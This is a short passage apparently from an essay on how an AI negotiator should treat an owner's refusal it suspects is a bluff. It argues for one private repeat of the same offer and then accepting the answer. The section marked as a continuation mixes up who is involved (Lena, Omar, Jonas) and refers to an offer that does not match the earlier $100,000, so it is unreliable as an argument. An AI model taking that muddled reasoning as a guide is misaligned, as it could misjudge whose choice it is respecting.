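In many cases, the AI could avoid ruling on whether an objection is sincere by asking again once there is nothing to gain from refusing. If it suspects that Lena is bluffing, it can privately repeat the original $100,000 as a final offer. If she accepts, the AI has not overridden either her stated value or her real one. She has to have a second conversation, but if the AI was wrong, she can refuse again.

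Owners who expect a second question lose nothing by bluffing on the first, so the AI can learn much only from the final answer. The AI also has to keep the terms the same when it asks again, so it couldn't then offer Omar $130,000.

Lena might also refuse again out of pride, because accepting would show that she had lied. Asking her privately and letting her change her mind without explaining why would help. The AI should ask only once more, since repeated questions could wear down Jonas as easily as they expose Lena. If she still says no, the AI has to keep its word, because otherwise it would again be deciding for her what her refusal meant.
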